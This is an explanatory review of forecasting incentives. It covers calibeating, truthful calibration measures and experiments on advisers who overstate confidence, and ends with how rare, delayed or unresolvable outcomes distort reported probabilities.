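Cara's refinement matches Ben's, so only her labels are wrong. Someone who hears her forecasts each morning can correct the labels by replacing each one with the frequency of rain on earlier days when she gave the same forecast. When Cara says 100%, he soon learns to say about 80%. In the long run, his Brier loss is lower than hers by at least her squared calibration error. Foster and Hart call this calibeating and prove that it works for any weather and any forecasts, even if an opponent chooses them.

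The corrected forecasts may not themselves be calibrated, but Foster and Hart also give a randomised method that guarantees calibration, and they extend their results to beating several forecasters at once. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) describes earlier work that also covers the logarithmic score. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) defines calibeating for signals of any kind, so the original forecaster could use words such as "likely" and "doubtful" instead of numbers.

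Calibeating gives an organiser a partial defence against misreporting. If a forecaster always says 90% when she believes 80%, and uses 90% for nothing else, the organiser can undo the exaggeration from her record. The organiser cannot undo coarse and compensating reports, because they put different beliefs under the same label. Nobody can tell from a forecast of 50% whether the event was a coin toss or one of the 12 that the forecaster knew would not happen. Rewarding low calibration error encourages this irreversible kind of misreporting.

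### Approximate honesty when outcomes arrive one at a time

A calibration measure is truthful if it is lowest, on average, when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. Even a measure that is always zero meets this requirement, so Haghtalab and colleagues add two more. With enough events, a measure should approach zero for correct forecasts (completeness) and stay well above zero for wrong ones (soundness). The Brier loss is truthful and sound but not complete, because a forecaster who correctly gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads still has an average loss of 0.25 after a million tosses.

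Haghtalab and colleagues found that none of the existing calibration measures they examined was close to truthful. Their alternative, subsampled smooth calibration error, includes each event with probability one half, computes the smooth calibration error of the included events, and averages the result over all possible selections. A forecaster who makes her errors cancel out over her whole record can't make them cancel out in every selection.

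In the coin example, the honest forecaster's total error is 6, which is the surplus of heads, and the compensating forecaster's is 0. When only a random half of the events counts, their total errors average about 3.3 and 2.1, so compensating still helps, but much less.

The guarantee applies to events that happen in sequence, may depend on each other, and have probabilities that the forecaster knows. An honest forecaster's expected error is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest that any strategy could achieve, however many events there are. The proof doesn't give a useful value for that multiple. One of its constants is about 258, although the true figure may be much smaller. A low error on this measure also doesn't show that a forecaster is an expert, because Haghtalab and colleagues prove that a forecaster with no knowledge can keep her average error close to zero over a long run.

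### Forecasts that guide decisions

People often use forecasts to make decisions. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is at least 50% will take it at 50.1% but not at 49.9%, although most smooth measures would hardly differ between the two forecasts. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, look for measures that protect such users. They start with U-calibration, which is the most that any user could lose by trusting the forecasts instead of acting on the best single probability for the whole period.

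U-calibration protects users but is far from truthful, partly because of the sudden change in behaviour at a threshold and partly because it can give forecasters a reason to exaggerate their uncertainty. Qiao and Zhao replace it with step calibration error. For each possible threshold, the scorer adds up outcome minus report for all forecasts at or below it, then takes the total that is largest in absolute value. To reduce the gain from misreporting, Qiao and Zhao also count only a random half of the events, as Haghtalab and colleagues do.

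When events are independent, an honest forecaster's error under the subsampled version is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. When events depend on each other, the guarantee requires some random noise in the true probabilities, which in practice could come from side information that the forecaster receives. The noise makes a probability unlikely to fall exactly where a tiny misreport would help the forecaster. The guarantee weakens slowly as the noise decreases.

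Qiao and Zhao show that some such condition is necessary. Without noise, any complete measure that protects all users has cases where an honest forecaster's total error grows in proportion to the number of events, while a dishonest one can keep hers to about the square root of that number, or 100 for 10,000 events.

### Exact honesty for a batch of forecasts

A forecaster cannot compensate for past luck if she must submit all her forecasts before any outcome is known. Hartline and colleagues designed a measure for this setting, the averaged two-bin calibration error, that is exactly truthful if the events are independent.

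1. Choose a boundary between 0 and 100% at random, and split the forecasts into those below it and those at or above it.
2. In each group, add up the reports, subtract the number of events that happened, and square the result.
3. Add the two squares and divide by the square of the number of forecasts.
4. Average over all possible boundaries.

To see why this is truthful, write p for the true probability of an event. The expected square for a group is

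(total of reports − total of true probabilities)² + sum of p(1 − p)

The second term is the contribution of luck. Its sum over both groups is fixed, so the forecaster can't reduce it by moving forecasts from one group to the other. The first term is never negative, and it is zero if she reports honestly. By contrast, the usual squared version of binned calibration error divides each bin's squared total by the number of forecasts in it. Luck then adds more to the error when the forecasts are spread over many bins, so a forecaster gains by pooling them.

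In the example with 100 probabilities from 1% to 100%, the expert's expected error under the new measure is 0.00167 if she reports honestly and 0.00169 if she says 50% every time. But if she always says 50.5%, the average of the true probabilities, the first term is zero for every boundary and her expected error is again 0.00167. The measure therefore doesn't penalize her for withholding everything she knows about the individual events.

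Hartline and colleagues prove that the tie disappears if the forecaster has to choose her method before she learns which cases will come up. Suppose the 100 true probabilities are random, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. Honest reports then have an expected error of 0.00167, compared with 0.0025 for saying 50% every time. In this setting, any calibrated forecaster's expected error is her expected Brier loss (0.167 for honest reports and 0.25 for always saying 50%) divided by the number of forecasts.

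The measure is also quick to compute, and small changes in the reports change it only slightly. But the proof assumes that the events are independent, because otherwise the separate contributions of luck don't simply add up. Forecasts about one election in fifty districts would break that assumption, because a national swing would affect every district.

### More than two possible answers

Lu and colleagues extend this method to questions with several possible answers. If the scorer applies the squared measure to each answer separately and averages the results, honesty remains the best strategy. In machine learning, though, people often score only the model's confidence in its top answer. Lu and colleagues warn that this isn't truthful, even with a measure that is truthful for two outcomes, because the forecaster can change which answer is on top.

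Suppose four horses have true chances of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%. An honest forecaster names the favourite with a confidence of 50%. If she instead gives the second horse 30% and each of the others 23.3%, the second horse becomes her top answer, and her confidence in it is exactly right. Random variation in the result contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to her expected error when she reports honestly and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 when she misreports, so she lowers her expected error by naming a horse that is less likely to win.

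To prevent this, Lu and colleagues add a penalty for top answers that turn out to be wrong. On the same scale, the penalty adds 0.5 to the honest forecaster's expected error and 0.7 to the other's, bringing the totals to 0.75 and 0.91. The penalty becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows, so the corrected measure still approaches zero for a calibrated forecaster.

They also compared measures on nine image classifiers, saved at many stages of training. Under the usual confidence-based errors, more accurate classifiers could look either more or less calibrated, depending on the number of bins. Under the truthful measures, more accurate classifiers had lower calibration errors whatever the number of bins. This is a practical reason to use the new measures, but no classifier was gaming its score, so the results don't show that a truthful measure changes behaviour. The ranking guarantees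 apply only to models that are already nearly calibrated.

### The limit in sequential forecasting

In *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove that no complete and sound calibration measure can be exactly truthful when outcomes arrive one at a time, even if the events are independent. They define completeness and soundness for a wider range of forecasts than Haghtalab and colleagues do, but reach a similar result under the older definitions.

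Gokul and colleagues' simplest example has, say, ten tosses of a fair coin followed by ten events that are certain to happen. About once in a thousand times, all ten tosses come up tails. The honest record then contains ten forecasts of 50% for events that never happened, and looks very badly calibrated. If the forecaster says 50% instead of 100% for the ten certain events, she has 20 forecasts of 50%, and half of the events happened. A measure that ignores the order of events and works as intended gives this second record a lower error. She can therefore lower her expected error by planning to lie in this case and be honest in every other. They use a longer argument for measures that depend on the order.

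The gain from misreporting can be extremely small, because the forecaster has to wait for a very unlikely run of outcomes. Gokul and colleagues use this to construct almost truthful measures. They take smooth calibration error, subtract an allowance for luck, treat negative results as zero and add a small multiple of the Brier loss. As the number of events grows, the ratio of an honest forecaster's expected error to the lowest possible expected error approaches 1 almost exponentially fast. Haghtalab and colleagues bound this ratio for their own measure by a constant that does not improve with more events.

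The drawback is that the measure overlooks moderate miscalibration. At one setting of the formulas, the allowance is 0.1 for 10,000 forecasts and 0.03 for a million. With 10,000 forecasts, someone who exaggerated every probability by nine points would usually stay within the allowance. Only the Brier loss would penalise the exaggeration, and at this setting it counts for a tenth of its usual value. The guarantee holds only for sufficiently long sequences, so organisers with a few hundred forecasts can expect little from it.

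### Paying for accuracy and using calibration as a diagnosis

An organiser who wants honest forecasts can avoid these difficulties by paying forecasters according to a proper score and reporting calibration separately. Foster and Hart also recommend testing experts by the Brier score instead of by calibration alone. The forecaster then has no reason to make coarse or compensating reports. If she says 50% for 12 events that she knows will not happen, each report adds 0.25 to her total Brier loss, even if it improves her calibration.

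She can still learn from her calibration record. Suppose events she gives a 70% chance happen only 40% of the time. If that continues, saying 40% instead would reduce her average Brier loss on such forecasts by 0.3², or 0.09. Because she is paid for accuracy, she has a reason to make this correction, but no reason to improve her calibration figure in ways that make her forecasts worse.

The diagnosis needs a lot of data. After 20 forecasts of 70%, the observed frequency has a standard error of about ten points, so a gap of that size is weak evidence of bad calibration. The organiser also has to group similar forecasts for the diagnosis to be useful. If each of the expert's 100 different probabilities had its own bin, her whole Brier loss would count as bad calibration, although every forecast was correct. Grouping is safe here because the forecaster's pay doesn't depend on which bin her forecasts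 fall into.

Measuring calibration gives forecasters no reason to misreport only if they gain nothing from good calibration figures. If clients choose forecasters by their calibration charts, or an employer hires from the top of a calibration table, a forecaster may again do better by saying 50% when she knows enough to be more confident.

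## Overstating confidence to win influence

Unlike clients who choose a forecaster by her calibration chart, many listeners have no record to look at and must choose whom to listen to before they know who is right, so they may go by how sure a forecaster sounds. If she is rewarded for being listened to, how much she gains by overstating her confidence depends on how listeners respond to stated confidence.

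### Two accounts of how listeners treat confidence

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested two accounts of how an adviser's confidence affects their influence. According to the confidence heuristic, people take confidence as a sign of competence, so the adviser who sounds surest has the most influence. According to the calibration hypothesis, people trust advisers who are confident only when they have good reason to be, and advisers lose more credibility from a confident mistake than from a hesitant one. Price and Stone published evidence for the heuristic in 2004. Tenney and colleagues published evidence for the calibration hypothesis in 2007 and 2008, from studies in which people were shown invented eyewitness testimony. An error badly damaged a confident witness's credibility but damaged a hesitant witness's much less.

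Tenney and colleagues think that listeners who know nothing about an adviser's accuracy presume her confidence is justified. Such listeners would favour the more confident adviser, as the heuristic also predicts. The two accounts make different predictions only when listeners can compare what an adviser said with what happened.

In the first study by Sah and colleagues, 184 people, mostly students, guessed the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. They divided their probability among 14 ten-pound ranges, received advice from a fictional adviser, and then could revise their guesses. Some advisers were about 95% confident in a single range and others about 30%. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either right every time or wrong every time, and participants learned the true weight after each one. Confidence helped the accurate advisers, but confident advisers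 who were wrong received low credibility ratings, as the calibration hypothesis predicts.

In the second study, where information about accuracy was either unavailable or costly, confident advisers kept their influence whether or not they were accurate. The more confident an adviser sounded, the less interested participants were in buying that adviser's results, so overstating confidence made participants less likely to check the adviser's accuracy.

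The first study gave listeners unusually clear evidence of overconfidence. A calibrated adviser who is 95% confident would be wrong five times in a row about once in three million attempts. By contrast, listeners could not tell from five forecasts that an adviser says 80% when she believes 70%. Even with such clear evidence, listeners punished overconfidence only moderately. Van Zant's *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)* cites correlations between an adviser's overconfidence and her credibility of −0.23 in the first study and −0.28 in the second.

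### Why an ignored adviser gains by gambling

A client who keeps track of accuracy can still give advisers a reason to misreport. Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, analysed a game in which a client bets on black or white in each round and follows one of two advisers. Both advisers see the same probability of black, which the client doesn't, and each announces a probability. After the result, the client updates the weight w of each adviser:

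new w₁ = w₁c₁² / (w₁c₁² + w₂c₂²)

Here c is the probability the adviser gave to the winning colour. In the next round, the client follows the adviser with the larger weight. Kurvers and colleagues adapted this rule from a 1989 model by Bayarri and DeGroot because it resembles how people choose advisers in experiments. They do not claim it is the best rule for the client.

Each round multiplies the ratio w₂/w₁ by (c₂/c₁)², so the logarithm of the ratio changes by twice the difference between the advisers' logarithmic scores. A client who starts with equal weights therefore always follows the adviser with the higher total logarithmic score. That score is proper, but the advisers care only about who is ahead, so they compete for a single prize that the client awards again in every round.

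Suppose the chance of black is 60% and the adviser the client currently follows reports 60%. The table gives the ignored adviser's chance of taking over in the next round.

| Ignored adviser's report for black | Client's weights are 60% and 40% | Client's weights are 80% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | **40%** |
| 60% (honest) | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | **60%** | 0% |
| 100% | **60%** | 0% |

An honest report never wins the ignored adviser the client's trust, because it matches the other adviser's report, and identical reports leave the weights unchanged. If she is only slightly behind, she can win that trust by exaggerating in the direction of the evidence. If she is far behind, she gains too little weight even if she forecasts 100% in that direction and is right. Her only chance then is to forecast white confidently, against the evidence, and hope she is right.

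The chosen adviser can protect her position by staying near 50%. Kurvers and colleagues solve the last round that matters, with weights of 80% and 20% and only ten possible reports. In one equilibrium, the chosen adviser picks at random between 44% and 56%, and the ignored adviser picks at random between 0% and 100%. With a 60% chance of black, the ignored adviser replaces the chosen adviser 24% of the time, compared with 40% if the chosen adviser were honest. They summarise the rational strategy as telling the truth when favoured and lying when ignored. This overstates the chosen adviser's honesty, since in this solution she says 44% or 56% even when the evidence points to 90%.

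### How people behave as advisers

*Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving* (Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people adjust their confidence in this way. In the study's game, a client looks for a coin in a black or a white urn.

1. The client chooses which of two advisers to follow in this round.
2. Both advisers see a grid of black and white squares for half a second. The proportion of black squares is the chance that the coin is in the black urn.
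3. Each adviser picks a point on a ten-level scale from "certainly in the black urn" to "certainly in the white urn".
4. Everyone sees both pieces of advice.
5. The client opens the urn that the chosen adviser recommended, and everyone sees whether it holds the coin.

The experimenters knew what was on the grid, so they could measure how far an adviser's stated confidence exceeded the evidence. In three versions of the experiment, a computer played the client and the rival adviser. Fifty-eight people took part online, 29 in a laboratory and 32 in a brain scanner, and each played between 130 and 280 rounds.

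Advisers stated much more confidence than the evidence justified (effect size d = 1.56, where d is the average gap divided by its standard deviation across people). They overstated their confidence more in rounds when the client was ignoring them than in rounds when the client had chosen them (d = 0.28).

People's tendency to overstate their confidence more when ignored is a smaller effect than their average overstatement, but it is better evidence of strategy. People who see a grid for half a second may misjudge it or use the top of the scale too freely. Either would produce a large average overstatement without any wish to influence the client, but neither explains why the same person would overstate more when ignored. In a model that Hertz and colleagues fitted to the data, the average overstatement was 0.67 and the coefficient for being chosen was −0.07, so most of the overstatement did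 not depend on the client's choice.

To make the client switch advisers, the experimenters weakened one adviser's evidence for stretches of the game, for example by showing 55 black squares when the true chance was 75%. An adviser with weaker evidence has more room to overstate and is also more likely to be ignored. Hertz and colleagues randomised the order of the evidence and the position of the coin to reduce such effects, but the weaker evidence may still account for part of the difference.

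Advisers overstated their confidence most when they had recently done better than their rival but the client had ignored them anyway. The same pattern appeared in a fourth version with 16 groups of three people, each with two advisers and a real client. About a third of the advisers in the computer versions differed from the average and became more confident when chosen. This tendency was stronger in people who feared negative evaluation more (a correlation of 0.25 among 69 participants).

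Money explains little of this, because participants in the laboratory and the scanner received a fixed payment however often the client followed them. In *Self-competence increases the willingness to pay for social influence*, Hertz, Tyropoulou and colleagues (2020) later let advisers give up some of their own pay to make the client more likely to choose them. Of the 49 people in each of two experiments, 39 paid at least once in the first and 38 in the second, although the influence earned them nothing. In a control experiment where paying brought only information about their influence, most people never paid. But the distribution of payments did not differ significantly from that in the first two experiments, so some people may have paid just because the option was available.

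### Caution after gaining influence

The 1989 model predicts that an adviser who has the client's attention will state less confidence than the evidence justifies, because she has more to lose from a bold mistake. Participants exaggerated less when the client chose them, but according to the fitted figures, they still overstated their confidence on average.

Zaatri, Aderka and Hertz (2022), in *Blend in or stand out*, found the same drop with 65 online participants in a shorter game of 70 rounds. The standardised coefficient was −0.08, a small effect in any single round but statistically clear over thousands of rounds. People with more social anxiety adjusted their confidence less to the client's choice. In further experiments, they tended to give advice close to their rival's. This hedging towards another forecaster suggests that wanting approval can shift stated confidence in either direction.

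### An honest adviser against a strategic one

Kurvers and colleagues then tested whether a strategic adviser would win over human clients. Participants played 20 rounds, choosing between two computer-controlled advisers who had the same evidence. One always reported it truthfully. The other did too, unless it had not been chosen and the evidence was weak, in which case it recommended the opposite colour to the one the evidence favoured, with medium confidence. This goes further than exaggeration, because the adviser's report is on the other side of 50% from its belief.

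The table shows how quickly clients moved towards the strategic adviser when evidence was weak. If the coefficients are on the log-odds scale, as is usual for choices between two options, a value of 0.05 would raise a client's chance of choosing the strategic adviser from 50% in the first round to 72% in the last.

| Experiment | Clients | Change per round (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 28 individuals | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.08) |
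| 1, paid for winning bets | 160 individuals | 0.10 (0.07 to 0.14) |
| 2, flat payment | 140 individuals | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.07) |
| 3, maximum uncertainty | 45 individuals | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.04) |
| 4, laboratory | 60 individuals | 0.09 (0.06 to 0.11) |
| 4, laboratory, majority vote | 30 groups of five | 0.06 (0.03 to 0.09) |
| 5, online | 50 individuals | 0.10 (0.08 to 0.13) |
| 5, online, majority vote | 25 groups of five | 0.10 (0.07 to 0.14) |
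| 6, joint decision after discussion | 50 pairs | 0.05 (0.03 to 0.07) |

Kurvers and colleagues report 802 participants in total, but these samples add up to 858. The strategic adviser gained influence in every experiment except the third, where the result was not significant. That exception fits poorly with their simulations, which had predicted that the adviser's advantage would grow with uncertainty. Majority voting should have strengthened the preference for the strategic adviser if group members had voted independently, but it did not. Discussing the choice with a partner did not remove the preference.

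The strategic adviser succeeded because of when clients switched. When the evidence was weakest, clients were most likely to change advisers after losing a bet on which the other adviser had recommended the opposite colour. The strategic adviser recommended the opposite colour whenever it was ignored. The honest adviser always gave the same advice as its rival when ignored, so a client who had moved to the strategic adviser had little reason to go back.

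Clients lost nothing by this in the experiment, because the strategic adviser told the truth whenever clients followed its advice. The strategy would mislead people who read both advisers' forecasts, such as an organiser who averages them. The experiments don't show that human advisers would discover the strategy. In the coin game, Hertz and colleagues measured how far people exaggerated, but did not report whether anyone deliberately contradicted the evidence.

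### Whether advisers believe what they say

An adviser who sounds too sure may believe her own overstatement, or she may be misleading only her listeners. To distinguish these possibilities, Van Zant asked people for the same judgements twice, once for an audience and once in private. If advisers had come to believe what they said in public, their overconfidence should have carried over into their private answers.

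In one experiment, 362 online workers predicted whether five stocks would be above or below a given price. They first told a partner how confident they were, and earned raffle tickets each time the partner paid to see a prediction. They then stated their confidence again in private, with a raffle based on the Brier score. Some filled in a sentence about themselves ("a __% chance that I can accurately tell you" where the stock would be), while others filled in one about the stock. In another experiment, 220 people all used the sentence about themselves, but only some earned tickets for being hired. In a third, 360 people gave ranges that should contain a stranger's weight 90% of the time, and some could earn more by seeming expert.

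The table shows how far public confidence exceeded private confidence, as an effect size d. None of the figures in the last column is statistically significant.

| What differed between participants | People | With more reason to look competent | With less reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence about oneself or about the stock | 362 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Reward for being hired or none | 220 | 0.49 | −0.18 |
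| Reward for seeming expert or none | 360 | 0.15 | −0.11 |

People stated more confidence in public than in private when looking competent mattered. In the two stock experiments, this did not significantly affect their private answers. Van Zant concludes that advisers exaggerated deliberately. The results are also evidence against the idea that people sound confident to be helpful, since they stopped exaggerating when it no longer benefited them.

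The private answers are not a perfect measure of belief. In the stock experiments, participants saw a table of the points they would earn at each level of confidence. Danz and colleagues found that such information pulls reports towards 50%, so the table could have made private confidence look too low. But participants without a reward for being hired saw the same table, and their public confidence was no higher than their private confidence. The gap was smaller but in the same direction in the weight experiment, which did not pay for accuracy and varied the order of the two answers. In that experiment, the reward for seeming expert also raised private confidence slightly (d = 0.19, not quite significant), so some self-deception is possible. Van Zant cites other research in which wanting to appear competent made people genuinely overconfident.

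Van Zant also asked professionals such as lawyers, accountants and consultants about their own behaviour. Of the 94 in the analysis, 37% admitted conveying more confidence than they knew was justified on an occasion when convincing someone of their expertise mattered for their job or pay, compared with 16% for an occasion when it didn't matter. These are recollections, but few people have a motive to falsely admit overstating their confidence.

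### Advisers who lose clients by overstating

Advisers might learn to stop overstating their confidence if listeners punished it. Van Zant tested this with 216 online workers who made ten stock predictions, either in private or as advisers trying to get hired. A computer played the advisers' partner, using a rule based on the choices of 101 people but designed to penalise overconfidence overall.

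In the first round, each extra percentage point of confidence raised the odds of being hired by 5%, so ten points would raise a 50% chance to about 62%. In later rounds, confidence made no difference after a correct prediction, but each extra point lowered the odds by 5% after a wrong one, so ten points would cut a 50% chance of being hired next time to about 37%.

The advisers still stated more confidence than the private group (d = 0.32), and the gap was just as large in the tenth round (d = 0.35). People in the private group became less confident after a mistake and advisers did not, although the difference between the groups' reactions was not quite significant (p = 0.085). The gap remained among the 31 advisers for whom overconfidence had been most clearly linked to losing work (a correlation stronger than −0.4).

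These advisers had only nine earlier hiring decisions to learn about the penalty from, and those decisions were partly random. Van Zant accepts that they might have learned from more feedback or clearer instructions. Another possible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that advisers raise their confidence when they are ignored, as many did in the coin game. If so, a client who punishes exaggeration by ignoring the adviser may encourage more of it.

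Participants were 81% confident on average but right 53% of the time. Advisers were only about three percentage points more confident than private forecasters, so removing the audience would have left most of the overconfidence in place.

### Listeners who distrust high confidence

Some listeners react against high confidence before they know whether it was justified. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) used questions with a tempting wrong answer to measure how reflective people were. Less reflective people took high confidence as a sign of expertise. More reflective people tended to see it as a sign of incompetence and considered a moderately confident forecaster more expert, unless the situation itself seemed highly certain. This pattern held both when people rated one forecaster and when they chose between forecasters, on subjects including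 financial advice and sport.

A forecaster with a reflective audience therefore has no general reason to overstate her confidence, but she may still have a reason to misreport it. If she believes an event is 90% likely and her listeners find a forecast of 70% more credible, she gains the most influence by understating her confidence.

Palmeira and Heath also found that forecasters seem more expert when their confidence varies from one prediction to the next, even if it is lower on average. This cue is sensible because someone who can tell easy questions from hard ones will be more confident about some than others, but it is easy to fake. A forecaster who believes every event is 70% likely could alternate between 55% and 85%. She would look more discerning, and her expected Brier score would worsen by only 0.0225 per forecast.

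### How close these tasks come to forecasting

Like real forecasting, the experiments involve numerical confidence, repeated judgements and, in most cases, outcomes that show who was right. But participants were given their evidence, and in the coin game they learned the result within seconds. Forecasters usually have to find their evidence and may wait months for an outcome.

Kurvers and colleagues designed their game for situations in which listeners know less than advisers, hand over future decisions to them and cannot easily predict the outcome. These conditions fit a company hiring a consultant or a reader following a pundit better than they fit Metaculus, where anyone can see a combined forecast and nobody has to pick one adviser. Forecasters on a platform may still want a following, but a published record of scores over hundreds of questions gives readers far more evidence for judging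 them than clients got from the game's 20 rounds.

The incentive to exaggerate also depends on when the client sees the adviser's confidence. In the games run by Hertz and by Kurvers, the client chose an adviser before hearing the new advice, so confidence could win influence only through its effect on the adviser's record. Hertz and colleagues acknowledge in their 2020 study that people often hear several opinions before choosing. In Van Zant's stock experiments, the partner saw the adviser's confidence before deciding whether to pay for the prediction. This is closer to how a client buys a forecast, and it gives the adviser a more direct reason to exaggerate.

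The wording of the question may also limit how far the results apply. Van Zant's advisers were more overconfident when they stated the chance that they were right than when they stated the chance of the event (d = 0.46). Forecasting platforms normally ask for the chance of the event, and with that wording public and private confidence did not differ significantly. An interviewer who asks a pundit how sure he is of his prediction is asking for the chance that he is right.

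## Outcomes that arrive rarely, late or never

In the study by Sah and colleagues, confident advisers kept their influence when listeners could not easily check their accuracy. Rare or late outcomes also help a forecaster who overstates her confidence, even under a proper scoring rule, because they reduce her expected penalty for misreporting but not the reward for sounding sure.

### How rare scoring enlarges an exaggeration

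A small model, invented for illustration, shows the size of the effect. As before, a forecaster who overstates her confidence by d gains b × d from an outside reward such as attention, and loses d² when the client scores the forecast. If she gets the reward at once but the client scores the forecast only with probability q, her expected gain is

bd − qd²

which is highest at d = b/(2q). The table takes a belief of 70% and sets b at 0.02, so that ten points of exaggeration bring an outside benefit worth only 0.002 on the Brier scale.

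| Forecasts the client scores | Best overstatement | Report | Added Brier loss for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 point | 71% | 0.0001 |
| Half | 2 points | 72% | 0.0004 |
| One in ten | 10 points | 80% | 0.01 |
| One in twenty | 20 points | 90% | 0.04 |
| None | 30 points (the most possible) | 100% | 0.09 |

The outside reward is the same in every row, and it has little effect when the client scores every forecast. When the client scores only a tenth of them, the forecaster exaggerates ten times as much. The loss to people who rely on the forecasts is then a hundred times as large, because it grows with the square of the exaggeration.

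A delay has the same effect as a lower q. Suppose the forecaster values a reward one year away at 90% of the same reward today. A score that arrives in 22 years is then worth about a tenth of an immediate one, so she exaggerates by ten points even if the client is certain to score her. Any doubt that the client will still be around lowers q further.

The client can compensate by paying more for each forecast she scores. If she scores one forecast in ten and pays ten times as much for it, the forecaster's best exaggeration falls back to one point. But the forecaster's income then depends on a few large payments, so a risk-averse forecaster has more reason to hedge towards 50%.

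### Random checks and selective checks

Rare scoring does not by itself distort reports. If the outside reward b is zero, the best overstatement is zero no matter how small q is. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, explains that a proper score stays proper when the client applies it only with some probability. A researcher could ask how likely each of ten studies is to replicate, and honesty would be the best strategy as long as someone might try to replicate at least one of them.

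Scoring only some forecasts weakens the incentive to research them. If the client scores one forecast in ten, research that would improve a forecaster's Brier score by 0.02 on a scored forecast gives an average improvement of only 0.002. She may give an honest first impression instead of doing the research.

Random checks leave honesty optimal only if the chance of a check doesn't depend on what happens. Write q₁ for the chance that the client scores the forecast if the event happens, and q₀ for the chance if it doesn't. Under the Brier score, the best report r for a belief p satisfies

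r/(1 − r) = (q₁/q₀) × p/(1 − p)

Sempere and Lawsen found this distortion in questions that can close early, where the factor was 26 in their main example. It can arise without any outside reward.

| Chance of a check if the event happens | Chance if it doesn't | Best report for a belief of 5% | Best report for a belief of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
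| 100% | 10% | 34% | 91% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The fourth row's name comes from *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), by Lerch and colleagues. They observe that the public often examines forecasts only after an extreme event, especially one that forecasters missed. If reviewers look only at catastrophes that happened, always predicting a catastrophe becomes a worthwhile strategy.

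*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday. The manager then asks whether this had been forecast, a question nobody asks on a normal day. Such reviews are unfair to honest forecasters. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance of selling out on each of 100 days and the shop sells out on 20 of them, she is perfectly calibrated, but a manager who looks only at those 20 days will see only low probabilities.

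Lehmann describes a case that fits the last row. A manager asks a forecaster for the probability that his firm will go bankrupt next quarter. She knows that a bankrupt firm won't pay her, so she maximizes her expected pay by reporting 0%, whatever she believes. Experts on global catastrophes have a similar incentive if they expect rewards to be worthless after a catastrophe.

A client can avoid the forecaster's dilemma by choosing which forecasts to score before anyone knows the outcomes. That doesn't help the bankrupt firm, which would have to pay before the outcome, so it could not base the payment on it.

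### A reputation that depends on one outcome

Election forecasters publish predictions for months, but there is only one result to score them against. Deb, Pai and Said (2018), in *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters*, model a client who watches such a forecaster and then decides whether to hire her. The forecaster receives a series of noisy clues about the winner. A good forecaster's clues are right more often than a weak one's, but the client cannot see the clues, and both kinds want the job.

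If the client could see the clues, he would do best to consider their consistency as well as their accuracy, because a good forecaster's clues agree with each other more often. But he sees only her reports, and she can make those agree even when her clues don't. Suppose the client hires anyone who names the eventual winner in at least four of five reports. A forecaster whose first two reports named different winners can qualify only by naming the same one in her last three, even if her later clues favor the other.

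Deb and colleagues prove that the client's best deterministic rule does not depend on consistency. He picks a date in advance, asks the forecaster on that date who is more likely to win, and hires her if she turns out to be right. She then has no reason to name anyone but the candidate she thinks is more likely to win.

The date matters because a very late prediction is too easy. In the table, each clue is right 80% of the time for a good forecaster and 60% of the time for a weak one, both invented figures. Each forecaster predicts the winner that most of her clues favour.

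| Clues before the prediction | Good forecaster is right | Weak forecaster is right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 20.0 |
| 3 | 90% | 65% | 24.8 |
| 5 | 94% | 68% | **26.0** |
| 7 | 97% | 71% | 25.6 |
| 21 | 99.9% | 83% | 17.3 |

The theorem covers any yes-or-no outcome, and it doesn't require the client to commit to the rule beforehand. He can do better if he is willing to hire partly at random and the run of clues is long enough.

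This rule encourages forecasters to be honest only about which outcome is likelier. The client can ask for a percentage, but he treats a forecaster who gave the eventual winner 51% the same as one who gave it 99%. A forecaster who benefits from sounding sure can therefore report 99% without hurting her chance of being hired.

Deb and colleagues cite field evidence that professional forecasters often send anonymous surveys the same numbers they have prepared for publication. They take this as a sign that the published numbers are honest, since nobody has a reason to lie in an anonymous survey. Gemmi and Valchev drew the opposite conclusion from the same habit, which is consistent with both readings.

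None of this works without a public outcome, because a weak forecaster can then copy any pattern of reports a good one might produce. A client who will never learn the answer has to compare forecasters with each other.

### Other forecasters as a substitute for the outcome

One substitute for the outcome is the average of other people's forecasts. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (2017) shows how to apply a quadratic score to this average, so that forecasters get their scores immediately. A forecaster then does best by reporting what she expects the average to be. If she believes 80% but expects the others to average 65%, she should report 65%.

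The method may still work where forecasters trust the crowd more than themselves. Lehmann reports that Atanasov and colleagues tested it in 2025 on low-probability events, where it produced more accurate forecasts than simply asking people and did about as well as the Brier score. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* found that scores based on similarity to other forecasters were valid and reliable measures of talent before any event had resolved. Using such scores to identify talent is easier than using them to set pay, because forecasters who know they are paid for similarity have a reason to copy others.

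*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to score forecasts on questions that nobody can resolve, such as how many deaths a mask mandate would prevent. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two independent groups. Each forecaster earns more the closer her forecast is to the other group's median. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends the method for existential risks, where feedback on accuracy is slow.

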